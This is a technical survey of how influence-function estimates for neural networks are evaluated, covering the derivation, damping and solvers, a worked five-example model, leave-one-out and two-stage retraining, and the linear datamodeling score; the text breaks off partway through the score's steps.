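# Reference targets for evaluating influence-function estimators: retraining, proximal responses and linearised objectives

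## What an influence estimate is and why its accuracy needs a reference target

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples carried less weight or were removed, without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using it to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Later work used it to relabel harmful data, construct data-poisoning attacks and study what language models learn from their training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

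An influence estimate is a prediction about a model that, in most cases, nobody has trained. To measure its accuracy, evaluators compare it with a reference target. Researchers have proposed several: the model that results from retraining without a given training example, averages over many retrained models, and the minimisers of modified objectives that keep the model close to where training left it. These targets can give different numbers for the same model and example, so a reported accuracy means little to a reader who does not know which target the evaluator chose.

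### The response function and its derivative

A model with parameters θ maps an input x to an output y = f(θ, x). A loss L(y, t) measures how far the output lies from t, the correct answer for that input. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over N examples:

C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ), tᵢ)

Let θ⋆ be the minimiser. Now take one training example and write ℓ(θ) for its loss. Lowering its weight by ε gives the reweighted objective

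Q(θ, ε) = C(θ) − ε ℓ(θ)

Each example starts with weight 1/N, so setting ε = 1/N removes the chosen example from the objective. The remaining objective is the sum of the other N − 1 losses divided by N, which has the same minimiser as the average loss on the smaller dataset. The response function r(ε) gives the parameters that minimise Q for each ε, so r(0) = θ⋆ and r(1/N) is the optimum without the example. Retraining searches for r(1/N) directly. An influence estimate starts from r(0), which training has already produced, and extrapolates along the tangent.

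To find the tangent, note that the gradient of Q is zero at a minimum. Along the whole path, then,

∇C(r(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(r(ε)) = 0

Since this holds for every ε near zero, the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero as well:

[∇²C(r(ε)) − ε ∇²ℓ(r(ε))] r′(ε) − ∇ℓ(r(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the term with ∇²ℓ drops out. Writing H for the Hessian ∇²C(θ⋆), the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, leaves a linear system and its solution:

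H r′(0) = ∇ℓ(θ⋆), so r′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ⋆)

These steps assume that r is a differentiable function. The implicit function theorem guarantees this under two conditions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research: the gradient of the reweighted objective must be continuously differentiable around θ⋆ and ε = 0, and H must be invertible. Then exactly one smooth path of stationary points runs through θ⋆ for sufficiently small ε. The theorem does not guarantee that 1/N is small enough.

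A first-order Taylor expansion completes the estimate:

r(ε) ≈ θ⋆ + ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ⋆)

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the removed example's loss rises fastest, and removing it lets the parameters move that way. The inverse Hessian scales the move. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move far along a direction in which those points' losses hardly change.

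Most users care more about a model's behaviour than about its parameters. Let q(θ) be the query, for instance the loss on a test input. The chain rule gives

q(r(ε)) − q(θ⋆) ≈ ε ∇q(θ⋆)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ⋆)

If q is a test loss, a positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats removal as a finite step along the reweighting path. The estimate uses first-order approximations of both the parameter path and the query as a function of the parameters, and either approximation can be poor while the other is good. Linearity also makes the estimate for a group of examples equal to the sum of its members' estimates, although the exact effect of removing the group is generally not the sum of the individual effects.

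Because H is symmetric, we can solve for H⁻¹∇q once per query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The solve takes a lot of computation, but it covers the whole dataset, whereas retraining needs a new run for each example.

Many papers use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang, Grosse and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues add weight to an example, which gives a derivative of −H⁻¹∇ℓ. Removal then corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the two minus signs cancel and the prediction for removal is the same under both conventions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses ε = −1/N for removal and calls the resulting change in the parameters the "parameter response".

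### What the derivation assumes and what researchers substitute

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian H is invertible there. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks usually do not. A network with more parameters than training examples tends to have many minima, joined by directions in which the loss does not change, and H is then singular. Developers also stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum H can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the classical formula is undefined in these cases. Strictly, H may still be invertible when it has negative eigenvalues, but the formula's result then no longer describes how a minimum moves.

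The usual remedy has two parts. The Hessian of a network's loss combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs with the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian drops the second contribution by treating the outputs as linear in the parameters:

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For any direction v, vᵀGv is an average of the terms (Jᵢv)ᵀHᵢ(Jᵢv). None of these terms can be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. G therefore has no negative eigenvalues, but some may be zero.

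Damping deals with the zeros. It adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry, so that each eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ. As Barez and colleagues point out, invertibility then holds by construction. With θs for the final parameters, at which training stopped, the estimate in common use is

θs + ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θs)

These changes fix numerical problems, but they also change what the formula estimates. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θs‖² to the objective, which keeps the parameters near their final values. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the altered formula approximates the response of a different objective, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which penalises departures from the final model's outputs and parameters.

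For a model with a billion parameters, G would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert directly. Researchers instead approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product, the vector u that solves (G + λI)u = v for a given gradient v. Three solvers are common.

- Conjugate gradient recasts the system as the minimisation of ½uᵀ(G + λI)u − vᵀu and improves a guess step by step, using only products of the matrix with vectors. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, so users stop much earlier.
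- LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) sums the first terms of an infinite series for the inverse and estimates the curvature from a small batch of data at each step. It often needs thousands of steps.
- EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces G with a simplified matrix that has one block per layer, builds each block from two much smaller matrices and then corrects its eigenvalues. The simplified matrix is cheap to invert, with λ added to each eigenvalue.

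Solver error is the difference between the exact solution of the linear system and whatever such an algorithm returns.

### A model with five examples

A small example shows this in numbers. The model is linear with two parameters, f(θ, x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the loss is ½(y − t)². There are five training examples, with correct answers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. They all have the input (1, 0), so the model predicts θ₁ for each of them and θ₂ has no effect on the training loss.

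The derivative of the training objective with respect to θ₁ is θ₁ − 2, so the full-data optimum of θ₁ is 2, the mean of the five answers. Training starts at (0, c), for some number c, and stops early at θs = (1.5, c). The second parameter stays at c because its gradient is always zero.

Even this model violates the classical assumptions. The gradient at θs is −0.5 in the first coordinate, so training has not converged. Every point (2, θ₂) minimises the objective, so the minimum is not unique. The Hessian H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, so it has no inverse. Because the model is linear, G equals H and has no inverse either, so only damping makes the system solvable.

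Now remove the example whose answer is 6, with ε = 1/5 and λ = 0.2. (That both equal 0.2 is a coincidence.) The gradient of its loss at θs is 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. G + λI has diagonal entries 1.2 and 0.2. The estimated changes are

first parameter: 0.2 · (−4.5) / 1.2 = −0.75

second parameter: 0.2 · 0 / 0.2 = 0

The predicted parameters are (0.75, c). If the query is the prediction on input (1, 0), it also falls by 0.75, with no further approximation, because the output is linear in θ₁. Suppose the query is instead the squared-error loss on a test input (1, 0) with correct answer 1. At θs, the loss is ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 and its gradient with respect to θ₁ is 0.5, so the chain rule predicts a change of 0.5 · (−0.75) = −0.375. This gives a predicted loss of −0.25, which is impossible for a squared error. Evaluating the loss at the predicted parameters gives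 about 0.031, a fall of only 0.094.

Whether −0.75 is wrong depends on what it should match. It is the exact solution of the damped linear system, so it contains no solver error. The value 0.75 may also look odd, because it is below 1, the answer for all four remaining examples.

### What a mismatch can mean

An estimate may disagree with a benchmark because of an error in the solver. For example, on the five-example model, LiSSA with a step size of 0.5 starts from the gradient −4.5. Each step multiplies the running value by 1 − 0.5 · 1.2 = 0.4 and adds −4.5 again, and the final value is multiplied by 0.5. One step gives −3.15, which becomes −0.63 when multiplied by ε. Two steps give −0.70, and the limit is −0.75, so running more steps removes this kind of error. Bae and colleagues cite a result that stopping LiSSA early amounts to extra damping. Consistent with this, an exact solve with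 λ of about 0.43 would also return −0.63.

The linear approximation is another possible source of error. The impossible loss of −0.25 came from extending a tangent too far, and no number of solver steps would remove it.

Or the benchmark may measure the response to a different change. If training continued on all five examples, θ₁ would rise from 1.5 to 2. A benchmark that trains to convergence measures this drift of +0.5 together with the effect of removing the example, but the influence estimate excludes the drift. A better solver or a better expansion of the same response function does not remove this difference.

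An evaluator who cannot separate these cases can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the benchmark value is −0.6. LiSSA stopped after one step misses it by 0.03 and the exact solution misses it by 0.15, so the evaluator would conclude that solving less accurately improves influence estimates.

Koh and Liang reported that their influence estimates stayed informative when the assumptions failed, but later comparisons with retraining in neural networks often found poor agreement. Many researchers then turned to indirect tests. In the most common one, the researcher corrupts the labels of some training examples, ranks all examples by influence and counts how many corrupted ones appear near the top. Bae and colleagues object that such indirect signals make it hard to improve the algorithms. They argue that someone working on the linear solver, for example, needs a well-defined quantity that the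 solver's output should approximate.

The five-example model shows why, if we suppose that the answer 6 is a corrupted 1. The table gives the predicted change in θ₁, computed in several ways, from removing that example and from removing one of the other four.

| Computation | Remove the example with answer 6 | Remove an example with answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solve, λ = 0.2 | −0.75 | +0.083 |
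| LiSSA stopped after one step, λ = 0.2 | −0.63 | +0.07 |
| Exact solve, λ = 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| No curvature matrix, only ε times the gradient | −0.90 | +0.10 |

Every row ranks the corrupted example first, with nine times the magnitude of the others, so every method gets a perfect score. A corrupted example tends to have a large loss and hence a large gradient, which alone can rank it first. This case is extreme because all five gradients lie along one line. In models with many directions, the curvature matrix does affect the ranking. Koh and Liang found on logistic regression that leaving out the inverse Hessian made harmful training examples look helpful. Still, a recovery rate reflects the size of the gradients, the curvature and the solver together, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

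A more careful indirect test has the same limit. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) split a corpus's sentences by whether they contain a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one GPT-2-type language model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that had the property, repeating this for training sizes from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept the test cases that only the full model got right and checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. With the most training data, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property for constructions such as "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30 percent, although this share was significantly higher for models trained on fewer tokens.

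The 30 percent figure does not establish that the influence estimates were inaccurate. Many of the sentences counted as misses were related to the reflexive ones. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". If it does help, a high influence score for it is correct. BM25, a search method that matches words and makes no prediction about training, recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly. The test suits the question Sindlinger and colleagues asked, which was whether high-scoring examples are relevant to the output. It also ranked the methods, with K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) ahead on all four grammatical phenomena, but it cannot show whether K-FAC did better because it solved the linear system more accurately.

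### Four demands on a reference target

A direct comparison avoids these ambiguities only if the reference target is itself a sound one. Four demands follow from the difficulties above.

The target must exist and be unique. After the removal in the five-example model, every point (1, θ₂) minimises the remaining loss, so "the optimal parameters without the example" refers to a whole line of points. We can restore uniqueness by adding a penalty that selects one point, or by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and the number of steps. Either choice becomes part of the target's definition and has to be reported with the accuracy.

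A reference target must be measurable above noise. One example among a million contributes a millionth of the objective, and retraining with another random seed may change the query by more than removing the example does. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity to randomness among the reasons why researchers doubt leave-one-out retraining as a standard. Noise also limits the score an estimator can reach. If the random variation in the measured effects is independent of the true effects and has the same variance, even a perfect estimator's correlation with the measured effects is only about 0.71.

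The error measured against a target must depend on the algorithmic choice under study. The exact solution of the damped system is a good target for comparing solvers, because an estimate of −0.63 is visibly worse than the exact value of −0.75. It is useless for comparing damping values if its own λ changes along with the estimator's. An exact solve gives −0.45 with λ = 1 and −0.75 with λ = 0.2, and each result matches its own target perfectly, so the scores give no reason to prefer either λ.

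Finally, the target must be relevant to the question users ask. A user may want to know whether a model would still give a certain answer if it had been trained without certain documents, and a perfect solution of a linear system may have little to do with that. Grosse and colleagues check their estimates against the PBRF, but they leave open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network's internal representations. This requirement often conflicts with the other three, since the quantities closest to a user's question tend to be the noisiest and the hardest to define. Leave-one-out retraining, the oldest reference target, is the clearest example of this conflict.

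## Retraining without one example

Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal check on an influence estimate: train the model again without the example and measure the difference. Let A(D, ξ) stand for the parameters that a training run returns, where D is the dataset and ξ stands for every other setting of the run. The effect of an example z on a query q is then

q(A(D without z, ξ)) − q(A(D, ξ))

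This expression has a definite value only after the evaluator specifies ξ and chooses the baseline, which is the run in the second term. On the five-example model, reasonable choices give very different values.

### Settings that change the answer

The initialisation can affect the comparison because, in that model, training leaves θ₂ at its starting value. If the query is the prediction on the input (1, 1), its value is θ₁ + θ₂. If θ₂ starts at −0.1 in the baseline run and at 0.3 in the new run, the change in initialisation alone raises the prediction by 0.4.

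The effect of removing an example also depends on the order of the data. Suppose training makes a single pass from θ₁ = 0, one example at a time, and each step moves θ₁ halfway towards the current example's answer. If the example with answer 6 comes last, θ₁ ends at 3.47. If it comes first, θ₁ ends at 1.125, because the four later steps mostly undo its effect. Without that example θ₁ ends at 0.94, so removing it changes θ₁ by −2.53 when it comes last and by −0.19 when it comes first.

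When training uses batches, deleting an example can also push every later example into a different batch. To avoid this, Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, kept the batches fixed and put an all-black image in place of the missing one. They trained 385 diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, all from the same initial parameters. One was trained on all 384 images, and each of the others lacked one. Because the black image is itself a training example, the experiment measures the effect of replacing an example rather than deleting it.

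The length of training also needs care. Suppose training on the five examples follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Starting from 0, the first parameter after time t is 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ), which reaches the final value of 1.5 at t = ln 4 (about 1.39). If we set the weight of the example with answer 6 to zero, the gradient becomes 0.8(θ₁ − 1) and the path becomes 1 − e^(−0.8t). The same training time then gives 0.67, a change of −0.83.

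Using a stopping rule can change the result. If training stops once the size of the gradient falls to 0.5, the baseline still ends at 1.5, but the run without the example stops much earlier, at 0.375. The change is then −1.125.

The scaling of the remaining losses also affects the result. Dividing their sum by four instead of five leaves the minimum where it was but speeds up training, so the run of length ln 4 reaches 0.75 and the change is −0.75. This happens to match the damped influence estimate with λ = 0.2, but would not match it with another λ. If the objective includes a penalty on large weights, the scaling also moves the minimum, because it changes the balance between data and penalty. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, averages over the remaining N − 1 examples and keeps the penalty fixed. Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of each example's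 loss, which leads to the same minimum.

### Cold start, warm start and two-stage retraining

The remaining choices are where the new run starts and what the evaluator compares it with. Three procedures are in use.

- Cold start: train without the example from the original initialisation, and compare the result with the final parameters θs.
- Warm start: continue training from θs without the example, and compare the result with θs.
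- Two-stage retraining: continue training from θs twice, once with the example and once without it, using the same batches and the same number of steps, and subtract the first result from the second.

Warm start is popular because it needs only a fraction of the original training time. On the five-example model, a warm start to convergence changes θ₁ from 1.5 to 1. This change of −0.5 is the sum of a +0.5 drift from longer training and a −1 effect from removing the example, which two-stage retraining isolates.

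Bae and colleagues call the effect of longer training a nuisance for anyone who wants to understand the removed example. In their illustration with a partly trained classifier, retraining without one point moved the decision boundary everywhere because the model fitted the other points better, while the influence estimate changed the boundary only near the removed point.

The nuisance can reverse which of two examples appears to matter more. Removing one of the examples with answer 1 gives +0.75 by warm start and +0.25 by two-stage retraining. Under the warm start, this ordinary example appears to have a larger effect than the outlier, 0.75 against 0.5, although the effects of removal alone are 0.25 and 1. A correlation would not reveal the problem, because adding the same amount to every measured effect leaves the correlation unchanged.

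The result of two-stage retraining still depends on how long the second stage lasts. After a further time s, the difference between the two runs is −1 + 0.5e^(−0.8s) + 0.5e⁻ˢ. It starts at zero, reaches −0.71 at s = ln 4 and approaches −1 as s grows. The table lists the values for removing the example with answer 6.

| Procedure | θ₁ in the baseline | θ₁ without the example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
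| Warm start, to convergence | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Two-stage, to convergence | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-stage, further time ln 4 | 1.875 | 1.165 | −0.71 |
| Cold start, same training time | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.83 |
| Cold start, same time, losses averaged over four examples | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Cold start, stopping at the same gradient size | 1.5 | 0.375 | −1.125 |

In this model, cold and warm starts lead to the same minimum if training continues long enough, because both begin with the same θ₂. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Bae and colleagues note that even for a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. A run from the initialisation and a run from θs can therefore end at different minima of the same objective.

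### Why the estimates work for strongly convex models

Most of these choices do not matter when the objective is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least some positive constant m, as in logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Every run that converges then reaches the same minimum, whatever its starting point or batch order, and a converged baseline no longer drifts.

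The remaining error comes from using a tangent to approximate how the optimum moves, and we can bound how far it moves. At the original optimum θ⋆, the gradient of the reweighted objective is −ε∇ℓ(θ⋆). If that objective has curvature of at least m, its minimum is at most ε‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖/m from θ⋆. With ε = 1/N and m fixed, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the tangent's error shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

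The first parameter of the five-example model has its optimum at 2. If we remove the example with answer 6, the undamped estimate of the change in this parameter is 0.2 · (2 − 6) = −0.8, while the exact change is −1, a relative error of 20 percent. If the dataset instead contains ten copies of each example and we remove a single 6, the estimate is −0.080 and the exact change is −0.0816, a relative error of 2 percent.

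This argument assumes that the model stays fixed while the dataset grows. Cui analysed convex models with a squared-weight penalty and random Gaussian inputs, in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. In that setting, the change in the parameters shrinks only like 1/√N and depends on all the other examples. A closed formula still predicts this change with an error of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. The formula uses the Hessian of the remaining examples, much as a Newton-step correction does.

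Koh and Liang first tested the convex case, training a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For one test image that the model misclassified, they removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence one at a time, retraining after each removal with the other images restored, and recorded the change in test loss. The predictions closely matched the measured changes, both with conjugate gradient run to an exact solution and with a stochastic solver.

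A later experiment relaxed the assumption of a smooth loss by using a linear support vector machine. Its hinge loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Because neither piece has curvature, the Hessian contained only the curvature of the weight penalty, and the influence estimates were far too large. Smoothing the kink when computing influence, without changing the trained model, brought the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the retraining results to 0.95 on the 100 most influential images. With a hundred times more smoothing, the correlation was still 0.91.

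The last test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, continued training from θs for 30,000 steps each time, and obtained a correlation of 0.86.

The retraining used a warm start, and the loss was still falling. Another 500,000 steps on all the data reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If every run used the same batches, this further drop in loss added almost the same amount to all 100 measured effects and did not affect the correlation. The correlation of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that the estimates put influential images in roughly the right order and proportion, but it doesn't establish that they predict the retrained model's loss.

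### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extended beyond one small network. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then obtained the target by removing an example and retraining from the trained weights for 7,500 steps. They compared the influence estimates with this target using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank.

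For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and 0.51 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, which brings the network closer to the strongly convex case. Without the penalty, the Hessian was singular and needed damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic approximation made only a marginal difference, so the solver was not the main cause.

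Basu and colleagues also retested the small convolutional network, on which Koh and Liang had measured agreement for the images whose effects were largest and easiest to detect. They reproduced the good agreement for the 100 most influential images, but it fell sharply for 100 images at the 30th percentile of predicted influence. Even among the most influential images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

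For larger networks, the target came from warm-start retraining that lasted 6 percent as long as the original training. The table lists the networks roughly from small to large and gives Spearman correlations over the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
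|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls steadily as networks get deeper. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks scored higher without weight decay, so it is a less reliable remedy than the Iris result suggests. Each entry is based on one test image and 40 training images. With 40 pairs, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

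Basu and colleagues checked whether the warm start had caused the problem. Retraining from scratch gave parameters close to those from the warm start and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Bae and colleagues later measured the gap between warm-start and from-scratch retraining separately.

The most informative experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 50 most influential photographs in turn and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data). All correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. As a control, they continued training for two epochs with every photograph included. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other, which suggests that longer training could easily outweigh the effect of removing one photograph. Basu and colleagues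 therefore questioned the retraining target as well as the estimates, and suggested removing groups of photographs.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They confirmed that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows with the network, which casts doubt on Basu and colleagues' suggestion that rising curvature explains the decline. They attributed the disagreement to the lack of statistical testing in the earlier work.

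However, their replication was only partial, because they retrained only the top layer after each removal and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the lower layers frozen, the top layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem, so good agreement at every size is less surprising. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that agreement dropped sharply as networks grew.

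Epifano and colleagues also tracked the test loss during the warm start. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network was leaving the minimum it had reached. An influence estimate describes how one minimum moves, so it cannot predict a switch to another. They concluded that flawed validation could account for at least some of the apparent fragility.

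### How long a prediction holds

In 2023, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions that might explain the failures:

- the objective is convex, so that each ε has exactly one set of trained parameters;
- the Hessian is invertible;
- the path that training takes can be ignored;
- if a method does follow the path, the contributions of separate steps simply add up;
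- the trained parameters change approximately linearly with ε.

They found ways around the first four. Convexity is unnecessary if we look for the point near θs where the reweighted objective has the same gradient as the original objective had at θs. When the Hessian is invertible, such a point exists for small ε and the classical formula gives its derivative. When the Hessian is singular, we can hold the flat directions fixed. On the five-example model this point is θ₁ = 0.375, the value from the gradient-based stopping rule. Retraining need not end there, and the other procedures in the first table end at other values.

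That leaves the path. TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients from saved checkpoints, follows the path but ignores the fact that an early change alters every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term. Their analysis also shows why the fifth assumption fails over time. Consider two runs that use the same batches, one with the altered objective. In each step with learning rate η, the altered objective adds at most ηCε to the distance between them, and the existing distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηA. Here C bounds the change in the gradient per unit of ε, and A bounds how quickly the gradient varies with the parameters. Compounding these steps gives the bound

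distance ≤ CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far. The bound is pessimistic for strongly convex models, where positive curvature pulls the runs together. This is why the two-stage difference settles at −1 on the five-example model. In a direction of negative curvature the runs move apart, and the most negative Hessian eigenvalue in Schioppa and colleagues' image network was about −5.

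Experiments on real networks gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training from a checkpoint. The networks were BERT, a language model, on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance from the unaltered run grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested the predictions themselves, using 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training from the checkpoint, subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss from the objective at every step, and compared the test losses with those of an unaltered run on the same batches. This is two-stage retraining in which the example is down-weighted instead of removed. For BERT, the correlation between the differences in test loss and the influence estimates was high after a few steps, then fell quickly until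 it fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

The weight given to the example and the choice of solver both complicate this result. If the batch loss is an average, a hundredth is 500 times the weight that one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images normally carries, so the altered run trained against the example. Truly removing the example would separate the two runs much less at first, and its effect might stay predictable for longer. With conjugate gradient, which assumes positive curvature, the correlations fluctuated around zero throughout. The estimates became predictive only after Schioppa and colleagues switched to a solver without that assumption.

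They conclude that evaluators should score influence estimates against a limited number of further training steps, rather than against retraining from scratch, and report accuracy as a function of the step. This makes the length of the second stage an explicit part of the target, but it leaves unanswered the question many users start with, which is what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example.

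### When one example hardly matters

Retraining from scratch remains meaningful even when influence functions predict its results poorly, but the effect of removing a single example may be too small to serve as a target. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how this effect changes with the size of the training set. For each generated image, they computed the images the model would have produced from the same random noise if one unit of training data had been missing. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The largest difference from the generated image, which they call the counterfactual radius, is an upper limit on the effect of any one unit.

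Retraining for every unit would have taken too much compute, so each model averaged the outputs of about 20 components trained on different, overlapping subsets. Omitting a unit meant dropping every component trained on it. The subsets were assigned so that at least one component trained on each other unit always remained.

Across 24 such models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius fell roughly as a power law in training-set size. The fit explained 85 percent of the variance for differences measured in pixels and 59 percent for differences measured by image content.

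Dropping components leaves fewer of them and also reduces the weight of other training images, so part of the radius may have nothing to do with the omitted unit. Dai and Gifford checked this by conventional retraining on MNIST. They trained two models on full sets of 256 and 1,024 images and one model for each possible omission, 1,282 in total. The radius again fell significantly from the smaller set to the larger one. This supports the trend at small scale, but the results for the largest datasets rely only on dropping components.

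When Dai and Gifford divided MNIST into 96 random units, so that each omission removed about 1 percent of the data at every size, the radius still fell significantly as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. The decline therefore can't be due only to one image being a smaller share of a larger dataset. Linear theory predicts such a decline for random groups. Near an optimum, the gradients of the training examples roughly cancel, so the summed gradient of k random examples grows like √k. If k is a fixed share of the training-set size N and each example has weight 1/N, the total effect shrinks like 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N for a single example.

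The decline is steeper for a single example. Suppose the effect shrinks like 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset, while the variation between random seeds stays the same. Averaging over K runs reduces that variation only by a factor of √K, so a dataset ten times larger needs a hundred times as many runs to measure the effect equally well. Using the same seeds and batches in paired runs helps only while the runs stay close together. This is one reason evaluators turned to scores such as the linear datamodeling score, for which they remove many examples at once.

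Removing one training example sometimes has exactly zero effect. Dai and Gifford trained a model on digits with only black and white pixels and generated 3,731 images. For 14 of them, omitting any single training image left every pixel unchanged. The correct effect for these images is therefore zero, and an estimator that returns tiny values is nearly right. But correlation is undefined when all the target values are equal, so an evaluator who scores by correlation cannot use these images to rank estimators.

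## Retraining on many subsets and with many random seeds

The starting parameters and the order of the data usually depend on a number called the random seed, so runs with different seeds produce different models even from identical data. This variation, called seed noise, affects both runs that leave-one-out retraining compares.

In the five-example model, the prediction on the input (1, 1) is again θ₁ + c. Suppose each run draws a new starting value c from a standard normal distribution. With a cold start and equal training time, removing the example with answer 6 changes the prediction by −0.83 on average. But the difference between two independent draws of c has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the prediction would rise in about 28 percent of single comparisons.

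Averaging over n runs with the example and n runs without it reduces the noise to 1.41/√n. To reduce the noise to a tenth of the effect, an evaluator needs about 290 runs in each arm, and those runs measure the effect of only one example. Since matched seeds help only while the runs stay close together, an evaluator can get a usable measurement either by removing more data at once or by averaging over more seeds.

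### From datamodels to the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets containing about half of the training set. They then tried to predict each classifier's output on a given image using only the list of training examples in its subset. Their predictor, a datamodel, is a linear function that gives each training example a weight and adds up the weights of the examples in the subset, plus a constant. The output they predicted was the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

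A datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, one for each training image, so fitting it takes a great many retrained models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the dataset. Each took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train about 40,000 a day. They reused these networks for every query. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs, in which most of the seed noise had already averaged out. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes a training procedure, not any particular model the procedure produces.

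Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a test for other methods. Instead of fitting the weights, an evaluator takes scores from any attribution method and checks how well they predict the outcome of training on random subsets. The resulting linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes five steps:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing a fraction α of the N examples.
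2. Train a model on each subset and record the value of the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded values and these sums.
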